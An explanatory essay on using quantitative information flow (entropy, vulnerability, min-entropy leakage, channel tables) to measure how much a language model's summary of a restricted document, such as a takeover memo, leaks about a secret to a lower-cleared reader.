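# Measuring leakage through model-generated text with quantitative information flow

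## Restricted documents, summaries and leaked bits

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures, in bits, how much an observer can learn about a secret from the output of a system with access to it. Researchers developed the theory for programs, operating systems and cryptographic hardware, where outputs are usually short and easy to list. The same definitions apply to a language model that summarizes confidential files, since the files are the secret and the summary's reader is the observer, although nobody can list everything the model might write.

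A company or a hospital keeps documents that only some of its staff may read but that contain information other staff need. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) point out that permissions apply to whole documents, that sensitive and harmless facts appear together in the same document, and that no file permission controls how a model words what it has read. In their example, an analyst who asks about quarterly performance should get revenue trends, while an executive should also get margin targets and merger plans. Suppose the organisation uses a language model, the *sanitizer model*, to read the restricted document and write a summary meant to be safe to release. A *lower-cleared reader* sees the summary but not the document. The *permitted content* is what the summary may tell this reader. The *secret* is what the reader must not learn, and the theory treats it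 as one value from a set of possible values.

For example, a memo about a planned takeover might name one of eight firms as the target. Staff outside the deal team know the eight candidates and consider them equally likely. One firm is in shipping, one in mining, two in retail and four in software. A sanitizer model writes a summary for these staff and may reveal only the target's sector. If the sector is software, four candidates remain, and if it is retail, two remain. If it is shipping or mining, the summary identifies the target even though the model followed its instructions.

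### Why a useful summary fails the strictest test

The strictest requirement for the summary is *noninterference*. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for a computer with several users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. Formally, if the first group's commands are deleted from any sequence of commands and the rest are run, the second group must get exactly the same output as before. For example, if someone in the first group creates a file, a user in the second must still be told that no such file exists. SRI, where both worked, credits the idea with giving military multilevel security its formal basis.

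The sanitizer model passes the test only if replacing the target in the memo with another of the eight leaves the probability of every possible summary unchanged. A summary that names the sector fails, because replacing a retail firm with a software firm changes the sector. Better training would not help, because the sector is permitted content and depends on the target. An informative summary could pass only if the permitted content were statistically independent of the secret, as the memo's date might be, but in most documents worth summarizing the facts are related. Goguen and Meseguer knew of this gap and explicitly excluded breaches in which a user infers unauthorised information from authorised information, as happens with the takeover summary.

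Outputs that satisfy noninterference tend to be useless. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a piece of writing. A second model then saw two pieces and had to pick the one that went with a given word. With stories it was right up to 79 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. With short jokes it did no better than chance, because the models fell back on stock jokes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Even this may not strictly be noninterference, because the other four words got a different joke. If the pattern is stable, a reader who knew it and saw the different joke could narrow the fifteen words to four.

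One can also keep the summary as restricted as the document. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes software for AI agents in which the summary of a classified document is also classified, and the programming language rejects any code that would send its plain text to an untrusted model. This protects the secret, but readers with lower clearance get no summary.

*Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) points out that a login program leaks something about the right password when it rejects a wrong one. Security engineers have long tolerated such leaks because they are small. To make the same argument for a summary, we need a unit for measuring how much it leaks.

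### Bits and entropy

A *probability distribution* gives each possible value a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The *prior* is the distribution the reader gives to the possible secrets before seeing the summary, here 1/8 for each firm. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Three such questions, each halving the list, identify one firm among eight, so the reader starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. In general, n equally likely values carry log₂ n bits of uncertainty.

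For values that are not equally likely, the measure is *entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

The sum runs over all possible values x. Dorothy Denning gives an example in her textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982). Three letters A, B and C have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The logarithms are 1, 2 and 2, and their weighted average is 1.5 bits. That is also the average length of the best binary code for these letters, which encodes A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11. Entropy is highest when all values are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

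The reader's remaining uncertainty depends on the summary. "Software" leaves four equally likely firms and 2 bits of uncertainty, "retail" leaves 1 bit, and "shipping" or "mining" leaves none. Averaged over the eight possible targets, entropy falls by 1.75 bits, though a measure based on the reader's best single guess gives a leakage of 2 bits.

### From whether to how much

For years security researchers asked only whether information flowed. Denning (1976) defined security as the absence of any unauthorised flow, and arranged security classes in a lattice, an ordering in which information may move only upwards. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), Millen recalls that tools built on such models reported flows that did not exist. Access rules, by contrast, missed some real flows, through paths known as *covert channels*. Millen had just proved that an experimental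 operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard set of rules on who may read and write what, when the kernel's designer explained how a high-level process could still signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota, which the lower process could detect.

Cohen (1977), in *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*, used ideas from information theory to define when one variable in a program depends on another. Denning remarked in the 1982 textbook that this definition ignored how probable each value was, and added the probabilities. Information flows from x to y when seeing y lowers the entropy of x, and the amount that flows is the size of that reduction. Several of Denning's examples use a whole number x from 0 to 15, with all values equally likely, so x has 4 bits of entropy. Copying x into y transfers all 4 bits. Setting y to 1 when x is at least 8, and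 leaving it at 0 otherwise, transfers 1 bit.

Another example shows that an output can depend on x without leaking information about it. It combines x with a random key by exclusive-or, as in the one-time pad. The result changes whenever x changes, but someone without the key learns nothing about x from it, because every value of x remains as likely as before.

*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) then connected this way of counting to noninterference. Millen objected that existing models showed only whether information flowed, not how much. Millen therefore treated the whole computer as a noisy communication channel, with one user's inputs as the channel's input, another user's screen as its output, and everyone else's activity as the noise. Millen proved that noninterference implies a flow of zero bits if the first user's inputs are independent of everyone else's.

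The reverse does not hold, as a toy machine shows. The machine has a single switch, which any of three users can flip, and the second user sees its position. The first user's flips affect what the second user sees, so noninterference fails. But if the third user is equally likely to flip the switch an odd or even number of times, and the second user cannot tell which, the switch's position carries no information about the first user. If the second user does know what the third did, the third user's flips no longer hide the first user's, and the switch can carry a full bit each time.

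Government evaluators wanted covert-channel rates in bits per second and issued guidance on what rates were acceptable. In the 2000s researchers applied these measurements to program analysis. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria used them for programs with both secret and public inputs, Köpf and Basin for side-channel attacks, in which running time, for example, can reveal a key, and Clarkson, Myers and Schneider for attackers with mistaken beliefs about the secret. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith described an emerging consensus that the information leaked is the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty, both measured by entropy (reproduced in Aarhus University's *Quantitative security*, 2025). Under this definition, noninterference is the special case in which the leak is zero.

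### The channel as a table

To do such sums one needs a description of the system, and the standard one is a table. It has a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible output, and the cell where they meet holds p(y|x), the probability that secret x produces output y. Every row adds up to 1. This table is the *channel*. If the takeover summary consists of a sector name and nothing else, it looks like this:

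| Target named in the memo | "shipping" | "mining" | "retail" | "software" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shipping firm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The mining firm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either retail firm (two rows) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any software firm (four rows) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Noninterference would require all eight rows to be identical. The sanitizer model and its instructions determine the table, which does not include the reader's prior. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues make the usual assumption that the adversary knows both the prior and the table. This is cautious but fairly realistic for a widely available model, because a curious employee could run the same model on invented memos and see what it produces.

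### How a language model fills in the table

A real summary consists of sentences, so the table needs a column for every text the model could write. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a prompt and a context and returns a probability distribution over all finite strings. Each of these distributions is one row of the table.

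The model never writes out the row as a whole. It produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in everything in its context: the instructions, the restricted document and the summary so far. From these it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole summary y given document x is therefore a product:

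p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Some invented numbers show how this affects the takeover summary. Suppose the model has written "The target is a". If the memo names one software firm, the next token is "software" with probability 0.7 and "technology" with probability 0.3. If it names a second software firm, with a slightly different business, each token has probability 0.5. Both wordings keep to the permitted content, but a reader who sees "technology" has some reason to lean towards the second firm, and the four-column table doesn't account for this. The stories that Holtzman and West collected leaked in much the same way. None contained the secret word, but their topic, setting and imagery gave it away.

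The user of a model can change how random the draw is. The *temperature* T is a number by which the software divides all the scores before softmax. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. At T = 0.5 the split of 0.7 to 0.3 sharpens to about 0.84 to 0.16, and at T = 2 it flattens to about 0.60 to 0.40. Division by zero is impossible, so by convention temperature zero means always taking the most probable token. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, with perfect arithmetic the same prompt would then yield the same text on every run. Each document has one summary, and its row contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. (If the rows stand for secrets, the picture is a little different. Many differently worded memos could name the same firm, and the row for that firm averages over them, so it can spread over several summaries even at temperature zero.)

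Setting the temperature to zero makes the channel much easier to calculate with, but no safer. Suppose a model summarizing one software firm's memo chooses "software" with probability 0.51 and "technology" with probability 0.49, and these probabilities are reversed for another firm's memo. At temperature 1, a reader learns almost nothing from a single summary about which memo it came from. At temperature zero, the first memo always produces "software" and the second always produces "technology", so the reader can identify the memo with certainty.

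A real server can return different summaries of the same document. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the processors also matter. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the routine that computes attention, a central step in these models, and got different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

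On a shared server, a row at temperature zero can therefore have some spread, partly because of other customers' traffic. These customers play the same role as the third user at Millen's switch. It would be unwise to count their traffic as protection, since a reader may be able to predict or influence it. Thinking Machines Lab also shows how to rewrite the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affects the text.

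## Defining the secret and what the reader already knows

Each row of a channel table stands for one possible secret, so nobody can fill in the table before deciding what the secret is. Suppose again that the takeover summary gives only the target's sector. The same summary, written by the same model from the same memo, leaks different amounts about different secrets. If the secret is which of the eight firms is the target, the summary leaks 1.75 bits. If the secret is whether the target is a software firm, it leaks 1 bit. If the secret is whether the target is the shipping firm, it leaks 0.54 bits, because a reader who gives that firm one chance in eight is already fairly sure it isn't the target. If the secret is the price per share, and the price has nothing to do with the sector, the summary leaks nothing.

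Two other decisions can change the figure just as much: what the summary is allowed to reveal and what the reader is assumed to know beforehand. A leakage of "0.3 bits" can't be interpreted until all three are fixed.

### Choosing the secret

The broadest choice of secret is the whole document. A summary cannot leak more about one fact in a document than about the whole document, so low leakage for the whole would guarantee low leakage for every fact in it. But every useful summary leaks a lot about the whole document, and calculating the leakage requires a probability for every document that might have existed. Arda and Yener (2025) encountered this problem in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, using a standard collection of about 300,000 news articles. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts.

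Using single words as the unit does not help much either. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, discuss the same choice for differential privacy, a technique that adds noise until changing one unit of the input barely affects the output. Protecting a whole conversation takes so much noise that it ruins the text, and protecting single words usually fails because the surrounding words reveal the secret. The researchers conclude that "language does not have a universal unit for sensitive information", and that what is sensitive depends on the setting.

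A named field, such as the target of a takeover or a patient's diagnosis, is much easier to handle because one can list its possible values, called the *candidate set*. Fairoze and colleagues used random numbers as secrets in their main experiments, so both the candidate set and the prior were known exactly. Each digit has ten equally likely values and holds 3.32 bits, so a four-digit number holds 13.3 bits. If the reader starts out thinking n candidates equally likely, the summary can leak at most log₂ n bits about which is the right one. A test with only two candidate firms will therefore never show more than 1 bit of leakage, even if the model names the target outright. The test also measures leakage only about the chosen field, so it would miss a summary that hides the target's name but reveals that the talks are failing.

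A yes-or-no property is simpler still. Fairoze and colleagues define a secret in general as a function that returns 1 or 0 for a given context, such as whether the user's stored memories mention a certain health condition. Such a secret holds at most 1 bit, and much less when one answer is far more likely than the other. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, the reader's initial uncertainty about a given patient is 0.08 bits. A summary that always reveals the diagnosis leaks 0.08 bits on average and would stay under a limit of 0.1 bits, even though, when a patient has the disease, the probability the reader assigns to it rises from 1 percent to 100 percent.

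Most restricted documents contain several things to hold back. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026), a benchmark for redaction, lists these as propositions, the smallest units of information that a reader can infer from the text. It contains 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State, and 8,053 propositions, which a language model drafted and two annotators corrected. The propositions include facts that the text only implies. For example, if a writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, one proposition may be that the writer belongs to that company. Security policies determine which propositions are sensitive, so the same proposition can be a secret under one policy and harmless under another. The benchmark has 187 of these policies, some as narrow as instructors' names and some as broad as all strategic business information.

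In the test, a model redacts a text according to a policy, and a second model judges, for each proposition, whether a reader could still infer it. GPT-5-mini had the highest removal rate, 80.9 percent of sensitive propositions after two rounds of rewriting, but it kept only 37.6 percent of the harmless ones. Blanking out words kept 73 to 85 percent of the harmless propositions but removed only 36 to 52 percent of the sensitive ones. The judge missed only 1.45 percent of the propositions that the original texts supported, and wrongly accepted only 2.62 percent after the supporting evidence was gone.

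Propositions are a good way to write down a secret, but the removal rate does not measure leakage in bits. The judge answers only yes or no, which cannot show that a redacted text might raise a reader's confidence in a proposition from 10 to 60 percent. Propositions also overlap. For an Enron email about financing an apartment complex, two of the ten listed propositions say that a "forward commitment" might reduce the equity needed, so adding up the leakage about each proposition would count that fact twice. The correct candidate set is every combination of true and false, and the reader's prior has to give each combination a probability. This is feasible for five propositions, which have 32 combinations, but not for fifty.

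### Permitted content and the leakage beyond it

Jeon and colleagues score the harmless propositions separately because a redactor could otherwise win by deleting everything. Arda and Yener give the theoretical reason why a useful summary must carry bits. They adapt rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how far one can compress something at a given loss of fidelity. The *distortion* is a score for how badly a summary represents its text, with 0 for a perfect summary. They then look for the least information about the text that a summarizer can get by with if its average distortion is to stay at or below D:

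R(D) = min I(S;T | ℓ(T)) / L

Here I is mutual information, S is the summary, T is the text, ℓ(T) is the text's length and L is the average length. The minimum is taken over all summarizers that meet the distortion limit. Arda and Yener prove that, apart from trivial cases, R(D) falls steadily as D grows and reaches zero only at a maximum distortion. A summarizer that returns one fixed summary for all texts of a given length achieves that maximum. If a summarizer has lower distortion, its summaries must contain some information about the text's content.

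Their toy example has four equally likely texts, 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, and four possible summaries, 0, 1, 00 and 111. The distortions below are theirs, and the bits follow from the entropy formula:

| Summarizer | Average distortion | Bits about the text |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Writes 0 for 0000, and 1 for the rest | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Writes 0 for 0000, 1 for 0001, and 00 for the rest | 0.25 | 1.5 |
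| Writes a different summary for each text | 0 | 2 |

The theory concerns bits about the text as a whole, and these need not be bits about the secret. (It also treats the text's length as known. The fixed summary may differ from one length to another, so even a summarizer that scores zero can reveal how long the document is.) In the takeover memo, though, the permitted sector depends on the secret target, so some of the necessary bits are about the secret. A limit on total leakage would therefore punish the model for doing its job. The quantity to limit is the leakage beyond the permitted content, called *conditional leakage*:

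I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

X is the secret, Y the summary and Z the permitted content. H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty of a reader who has learned the permitted content and nothing else, and H(X|Y,Z) is what remains once that reader has also seen the summary. A standard identity, the chain rule, says that the two parts add up to the total:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

For the takeover memo the first part comes straight from the list of firms:

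| Sector | Probability | Bits the sector gives | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | 1/8 | 3 | 0 |
| Mining | 1/8 | 3 | 0 |
| Retail | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| Software | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.75 | 1.25 |

The sanitizer model can still leak 1.25 of the reader's 3 bits, as shown in the last column. If it always adds the city where the target has its headquarters, and no two firms in a sector share a city, all 1.25 bits leak. If it instead always mentions whether the target is listed on a stock exchange, and one retail firm and two software firms are listed, that detail halves the candidates in both sectors and leaks 0.75 bits on average. Word choice usually leaks far less. In the earlier example, the model wrote "software" rather than "technology" with probability 0.7 for one software firm and 0.5 for another. If each probability applies to two of the four software firms, the choice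 of word leaks 0.03 bits when the target is a software firm, and 0.015 bits averaged over all eight firms.

The table also shows that the conditional figure leaves out what the permitted content reveals. If the target is the shipping firm, conditional leakage is zero whatever the model writes, because the permitted content has already identified the target. A model can therefore score perfectly while readers learn the secret one time in four. This problem comes from what was permitted, and it can be found without running any model, by calculating the first part of the sum and looking for rows where no uncertainty remains. Merging shipping and mining into a single category fixes it in this example. The permitted content then reveals 1.5 bits and never identifies a firm by itself.

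Permitted content also differs from reader to reader. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tests a filter for messages between AI agents that decides separately for each recipient what to let through. The test has 34,581 cases where the recipient should not get a value and 303 where the recipient should get it, and the paper reports a separate rate for each group. A single pooled score would barely change if the filter blocked every permitted value, because those cases are so few.

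Other measures of leakage also have conditional versions. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) defines one for maximal leakage, a bound that needs no prior, and shows that conditional maximal leakage is never less than the conditional mutual information used here. In that definition, Z is anything the reader has besides the summary, so the formula also covers outside knowledge.

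### What the reader already knows

So far we have assumed that the reader considers all eight firms equally likely. A reader who has heard a reliable rumour that the target is a software firm learns nothing from a summary that names the sector, because the same four candidates remain. If the rumour is instead that the target is not a software firm, the reader starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and the summary removes 1.5 of them.

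Outside knowledge lowers the leakage in these two cases, but it can also raise it. Suppose the summary describes the target as the third firm on the board's shortlist. To a reader who doesn't know the order, all eight firms remain equally likely and the leakage is zero, but a colleague who has seen the shortlist learns all 3 bits. This is again the one-time pad from Denning's textbook, with the shortlist as the key. Whether outside knowledge raises or lowers the leakage depends on the case, and *Robustness of Maximal α-Leakage to Side Information* (2019) accordingly lets the reader's side information be related to the secret in any way.

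In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested ways of sanitizing two datasets: MedQA, whose medical exam questions include patient profiles, and WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. They broke each original record into single claims and gave the attacker three random claims, reworded, to represent what an acquaintance might know. A search program used these to find the most likely match among the sanitized records. A language model then compared that record with the original, claim by claim, to measure how much it revealed.

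A high score in such a test could mean that the three claims were enough to infer the rest. Xin and colleagues checked this by scoring the three claims alone, as if they were the sanitized record. The claims revealed 20 percent of the original information on MedQA and 35 percent on WildChat. When the attacker also had the sanitized MedQA records, the figure rose to between 45 and 74 percent for the methods without differential privacy. It was highest for a commercial Microsoft tool that blanks out names, dates and other identifiers. So most of what the attacker learned on MedQA came from the sanitized text.

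The baseline also changes how to read the low scores. Synthetic MedQA records made with differential privacy revealed about 10 percent. That is less than the attacker's three claims revealed by themselves, though without the baseline it would look like a small leak. The records also didn't help a model answer the exam questions, since it got 42 percent right with them and 44 percent with no patient record.

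Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a rough estimate of the leakage, because the percentages are graded shares of claims, not bits. Even the unaltered MedQA records scored only 85 percent, presumably in part because the search found the right record just 92 percent of the time. Xin and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because a better attack might recover more.

The result also depends on which claims the attacker has. One sanitization method has a language model repeatedly guess personal attributes, such as age and sex, and remove the details that revealed them. An attacker with the first three claims of a MedQA record, typically age, sex and main complaint, found the right sanitized record 39 percent of the time. An attacker with the last three, which tend to be lab results and similar details, found it 64 percent of the time. Testing only the first attacker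 would have made the method look much safer than it is.

Readers who use a language model can also draw on the information it learned in training. Jeon and colleagues warn that their judge may have been trained on the Enron emails and so "infer" a fact that the redaction removed. This is a flaw for the purpose of their evaluation, as they say. But if a company's old documents had leaked onto the internet, a judge trained on them would accurately represent what a reader could infer.

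### When the reader is wrong

A prior can also be mistaken, and then the usual subtraction gives strange results. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone (2016), in *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, separate what an attacker believes from what is likely. The attacker guesses the value that seems most probable, and the real probabilities determine how often that guess is right. In one example, a secret has four possible values with real probabilities 0.49, 0.01, 0.49 and 0.01, but the attacker is 97 percent sure that it is the second. The attacker's guess is right 1 percent of the time before seeing a program's output and about 51 percent of the time after. On a logarithmic scale, that is a leakage of 5.65 bits, although a secret with four values holds at most 2, because most of the measured leakage comes from correcting the attacker's mistake.

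With the same program, an attacker whose beliefs are nearly right goes from a 49 percent to a 98 percent chance of guessing the secret. The leakage is only 1 bit, even though this attacker ends up almost certain of the secret. An older measure, based on the accuracy of the attacker's belief, has the same problem. *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) gives an example where that measure yields a flow of 5.64 bits for a password with three possible values, which takes at most 1.58 bits to store.

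Hamadou and colleagues also prove that an attacker with wrong beliefs never guesses better than one who knows the real probabilities, either before or after seeing the output. The cautious choice is therefore to assume a reader with accurate beliefs, and to report both the leakage and that reader's chance of guessing the secret correctly after seeing the summary.

Even with an accurate prior, the leakage calculated for a single summary, rather than averaged over all summaries, can be negative. In *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) discuss a secret with three values whose probabilities are 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The output rules out the likely value and leaves the other two equally probable. Entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1, so subtracting the new entropy from the old gives a leakage of −0.33 bits, even though the observer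 has learned something. They propose judging the old belief against the best distribution now available. By that standard, the observer's earlier guess had no chance of being right, and the new one has an even chance. A filter that used the subtraction to check summaries one at a time before release would approve the summaries that surprise the reader most.

### The output is everything the reader sees

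The columns of the channel table should cover everything the reader can observe, which is often more than the wording. Fairoze and colleagues list response length, formatting and style among the things that vary with a secret in the model's context. They tried to infer 15 facts about users from Claude Opus 4.6's routine answers. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a judge that checked whether the answers stated, paraphrased or implied the fact scored 0.058, while a decoder trained on the model's outputs scored 0.319.

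A refusal is also an output. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) points out that an attacker may learn from the replies "I cannot provide that information" and "I'm sorry, I don't know" whether the model has the information. If a sanitizer model summarizes every memo except those about a takeover, its refusals reveal that there is a takeover.

Software around the model may pass on still more. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied a model that summarizes hospital stays. Such systems may store the model's internal vectors, which are lists of numbers representing the input, for search or auditing. Liu and colleagues tried to predict the race recorded in the patient's file from these vectors. The five groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. When they trained the model to hide race in the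 vector for the prompt's last token, the accuracy of predictions from that vector fell to about 20 percent. Predictions from the average of all the prompt's vectors were still right about 32 percent of the time, so testing only the last token's vector would have missed the leak.

Predictions from the model's summaries were right 29.9 percent of the time, compared with 29.8 percent for summaries written by people. This suggests that much of the signal comes from the medical facts a summary needs to report, not from a quirk of the model. Whether that signal counts as leakage beyond the permitted content depends on the earlier choice of which medical facts the reader is allowed to have.

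### The order in which to decide

The secret comes first because the other choices refer to it. It should be a list of candidates that is sure to contain the truth. If the secret covers only what is easiest to list, usually names and numbers, the result measures the leakage of those items and not of the whole document.

The test designer should next write down the permitted content, before anyone reads the model's summaries. If the designer reads the summaries first and then permits whatever they contain, conditional leakage is zero by construction.

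The next step is to set the prior, which represents what the reader already knows. It is safer to calculate leakage for several readers, such as a newcomer, a colleague who follows the trade press and someone who has seen the shortlist, than to assume a single reader who knows as much as possible. That assumption can seem cautious, but a reader who already knows the target has nothing left to learn, so every summary scores zero. The permitted content also needs rechecking for each reader, because someone who has ruled out one of the two retail firms can identify the target from the word "retail".

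The last thing to specify is what the reader observes, which depends on how the organisation delivers the summary. The usual mistake is to test text saved in a file when the real reader uses an application that also shows refusals or lets them search stored vectors. In the finished specification for the takeover memo, the secret is the target, one of eight named firms. The summary is allowed to reveal the sector, with shipping and mining merged. One reader considers the eight firms equally likely, and another has also seen the shortlist. Both see the text, its length and any refusal.

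## Choosing a measure of leakage

Once the specification is finished, we still have to choose a way to measure how much the summary helps a reader. For example, a summary might name only the takeover target's sector, with shipping and mining still separate, to a reader who considers the eight firms equally likely. One common measure puts the leakage at 1.75 bits and another at 2 bits, while the reader's chance of naming the target rises by 3/8. All three figures are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what the reader is trying to do, and for some systems the measures give very different results.

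### Three figures for one summary

*Shannon leakage* is the average fall in the reader's uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

This is the subtraction that gave 1.75 bits, with X as the secret and Y as the summary. When the secret fully determines the summary, we can calculate the leakage more simply as the entropy of the summary. The four sector names have probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so their entropy is also 1.75 bits.

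*Vulnerability* is the probability that a reader who guesses as well as possible names the secret in one try. Before and after the summary it is:

V(X) = max p(x)

V(X|Y) = Σ max p(x) · p(y|x)

Both maxima run over the secrets x, and the sum runs over the summaries y. Calculating the second quantity means multiplying each entry in the channel table by the prior probability of its row, taking the largest product in each column, and adding these up. Each of the four columns in the takeover table contributes 1/8, so vulnerability rises from 1/8 to 1/2.

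*Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the factor by which vulnerability rises, and *additive leakage* is the plain difference:

Min-entropy leakage = log₂(V(X|Y) / V(X)) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

Additive leakage = V(X|Y) − V(X) = 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8

Min-entropy leakage is 2 bits and Shannon leakage is 1.75 because the two measures average and take logarithms in opposite orders. "Shipping" and "mining" each multiply the reader's chance of a correct guess by 8, "retail" multiplies it by 4 and "software" by 2. Min-entropy leakage first averages these factors, weighted by how often each summary occurs, which gives 4, and then takes the logarithm, which gives 2 bits. Shannon leakage takes the logarithms first (3, 3, 2 and 1) and then averages them with the same weights, which gives 1.75. Min-entropy leakage therefore gives more weight to the summaries that reveal the most.

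### Smith's two programs

Geoffrey Smith showed in 2009 how large the gap can become, and course slides from Aarhus University reproduce his argument. The secret is a whole number 8k bits long, where k is at least 2, and all values are equally likely. An *all-or-nothing program* prints the number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. A *last-bits program* always prints only the last k + 1 bits of the number.

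Both programs give a fixed output for each secret, so their Shannon leakage is the entropy of the output. The last-bits program has 2^(k+1) equally likely outputs and leaks k + 1 bits. The all-or-nothing program prints 1 with probability 7/8, and it prints each multiple of 8 with probability 2^(−8k). Together the multiples of 8 account for the remaining 1/8, so the entropy is:

(7/8) · log₂(8/7) + (1/8) · 8k ≈ k + 0.169

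By this measure the last-bits program is slightly worse. But someone who sees the output of the all-or-nothing program can name the whole secret at least one time in eight, whereas with the last-bits program the chance is 2^(−7k+1). For a 64-bit secret, where k = 8, the figures are:

| | All-or-nothing program | Last-bits program |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Entropy left | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
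| Chance of a correct guess | 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

Learning all 8k bits an eighth of the time contributes k bits to the average, about as much as learning k + 1 bits every time, so the average barely distinguishes the two cases. It would also make a sanitizer model look safer than it is if the model usually writes harmless summaries but sometimes names the target.

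Smith also considered whether an inequality could turn the remaining entropy into a useful limit on guessing. Fano's inequality gives a minimum probability that the guess is wrong. For a program that prints the last 5 bits of a 32-bit number, that minimum is 81 percent, but the guess actually succeeds only once in 134 million tries. No general inequality of this kind could do much better, because a secret that is nearly safe can have the same remaining entropy as one that an observer often knows outright. The all-or-nothing program is an example of the second case, and its true failure rate of 7/8 is close to Fano's minimum when k is large.

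Smith proposed defining leakage through vulnerability, the probability that an observer guesses the secret in one try, so that the security guarantee is part of the definition. The guarantee also covers multiple guesses, since an observer with m guesses succeeds with probability at most m times the vulnerability. If the vulnerability is one in a billion, an observer with ten guesses succeeds with probability at most one in a hundred million.

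### Ratio or difference

Measuring leakage as a ratio can make a trivial leak look serious. Suppose a password is one of a million equally likely values, and a program reveals only whether it equals one particular value. The chance of guessing the password rises from one in a million to two in a million. The min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, the same as for a summary that raises a reader's chance from 1/2 to certainty. The password program's Shannon leakage is about 0.00002 bits, and its additive leakage is 0.000001.

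Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give a more extreme case in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, where a system raises vulnerability from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−700). Measured by the ratio, the system leaks 300 bits, but the secret is still practically impossible to guess. Differences can mislead too. Rises from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and from 0.4 to 0.7 both give a difference of 0.3, although the first turns a safe secret into an exposed one. They tentatively suggest treating leakage as significant only when both the ratio and the difference are large.

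Measuring leakage as a ratio or as a difference gives the same ranking of two sanitizer models, as long as the secret and the reader are the same. Both models then start from the same vulnerability, so the one with the larger ratio also has the larger difference. The choice of measure matters when someone sets a limit or compares leakage about different secrets.

### The case for Shannon leakage

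Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, objected that Smith's comparison depends on a uniform prior. If the secret number is never divisible by 8, the all-or-nothing program always prints 1 and leaks nothing. The last-bits program still narrows the possibilities, so it is the more dangerous of the two, even if the observer has only one guess. Malacaria grants that such a prior may look pathological, but argues that a judgement about a program's code should not depend on a distribution unrelated to the code.

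This objection rests on a theorem about programs with a fixed output for each secret. Such a program sorts the secrets into groups whose members an observer cannot tell apart. One program *refines* another if it only splits the other's groups further. Malacaria proves that one program refines another exactly when it has at least as much Shannon leakage under every prior, and also exactly when it gives at least as good a chance of guessing the secret, in any number of tries, under every prior. A summary that separates shipping from mining refines one that merges them, so it leaks at least as much by all these measures, whatever the reader's prior. The measures can rank two programs in opposite orders only when neither refines the other, as with Smith's pair.

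Alvim and colleagues cite a similar result for channels whose outputs involve chance. Channel B never leaks more than channel A, under any prior and any measure in a very broad family, if and only if someone could produce B's output by processing A's output without access to the secret.

These theorems limit the scope of Smith's argument but do not refute it. Two sanitizer models will usually differ in many small choices of wording, so one is unlikely to refine the other. An organisation also tends to know something about its readers. If the eight firms are about equally likely, knowing that some other prior would reverse the ranking is of little use.

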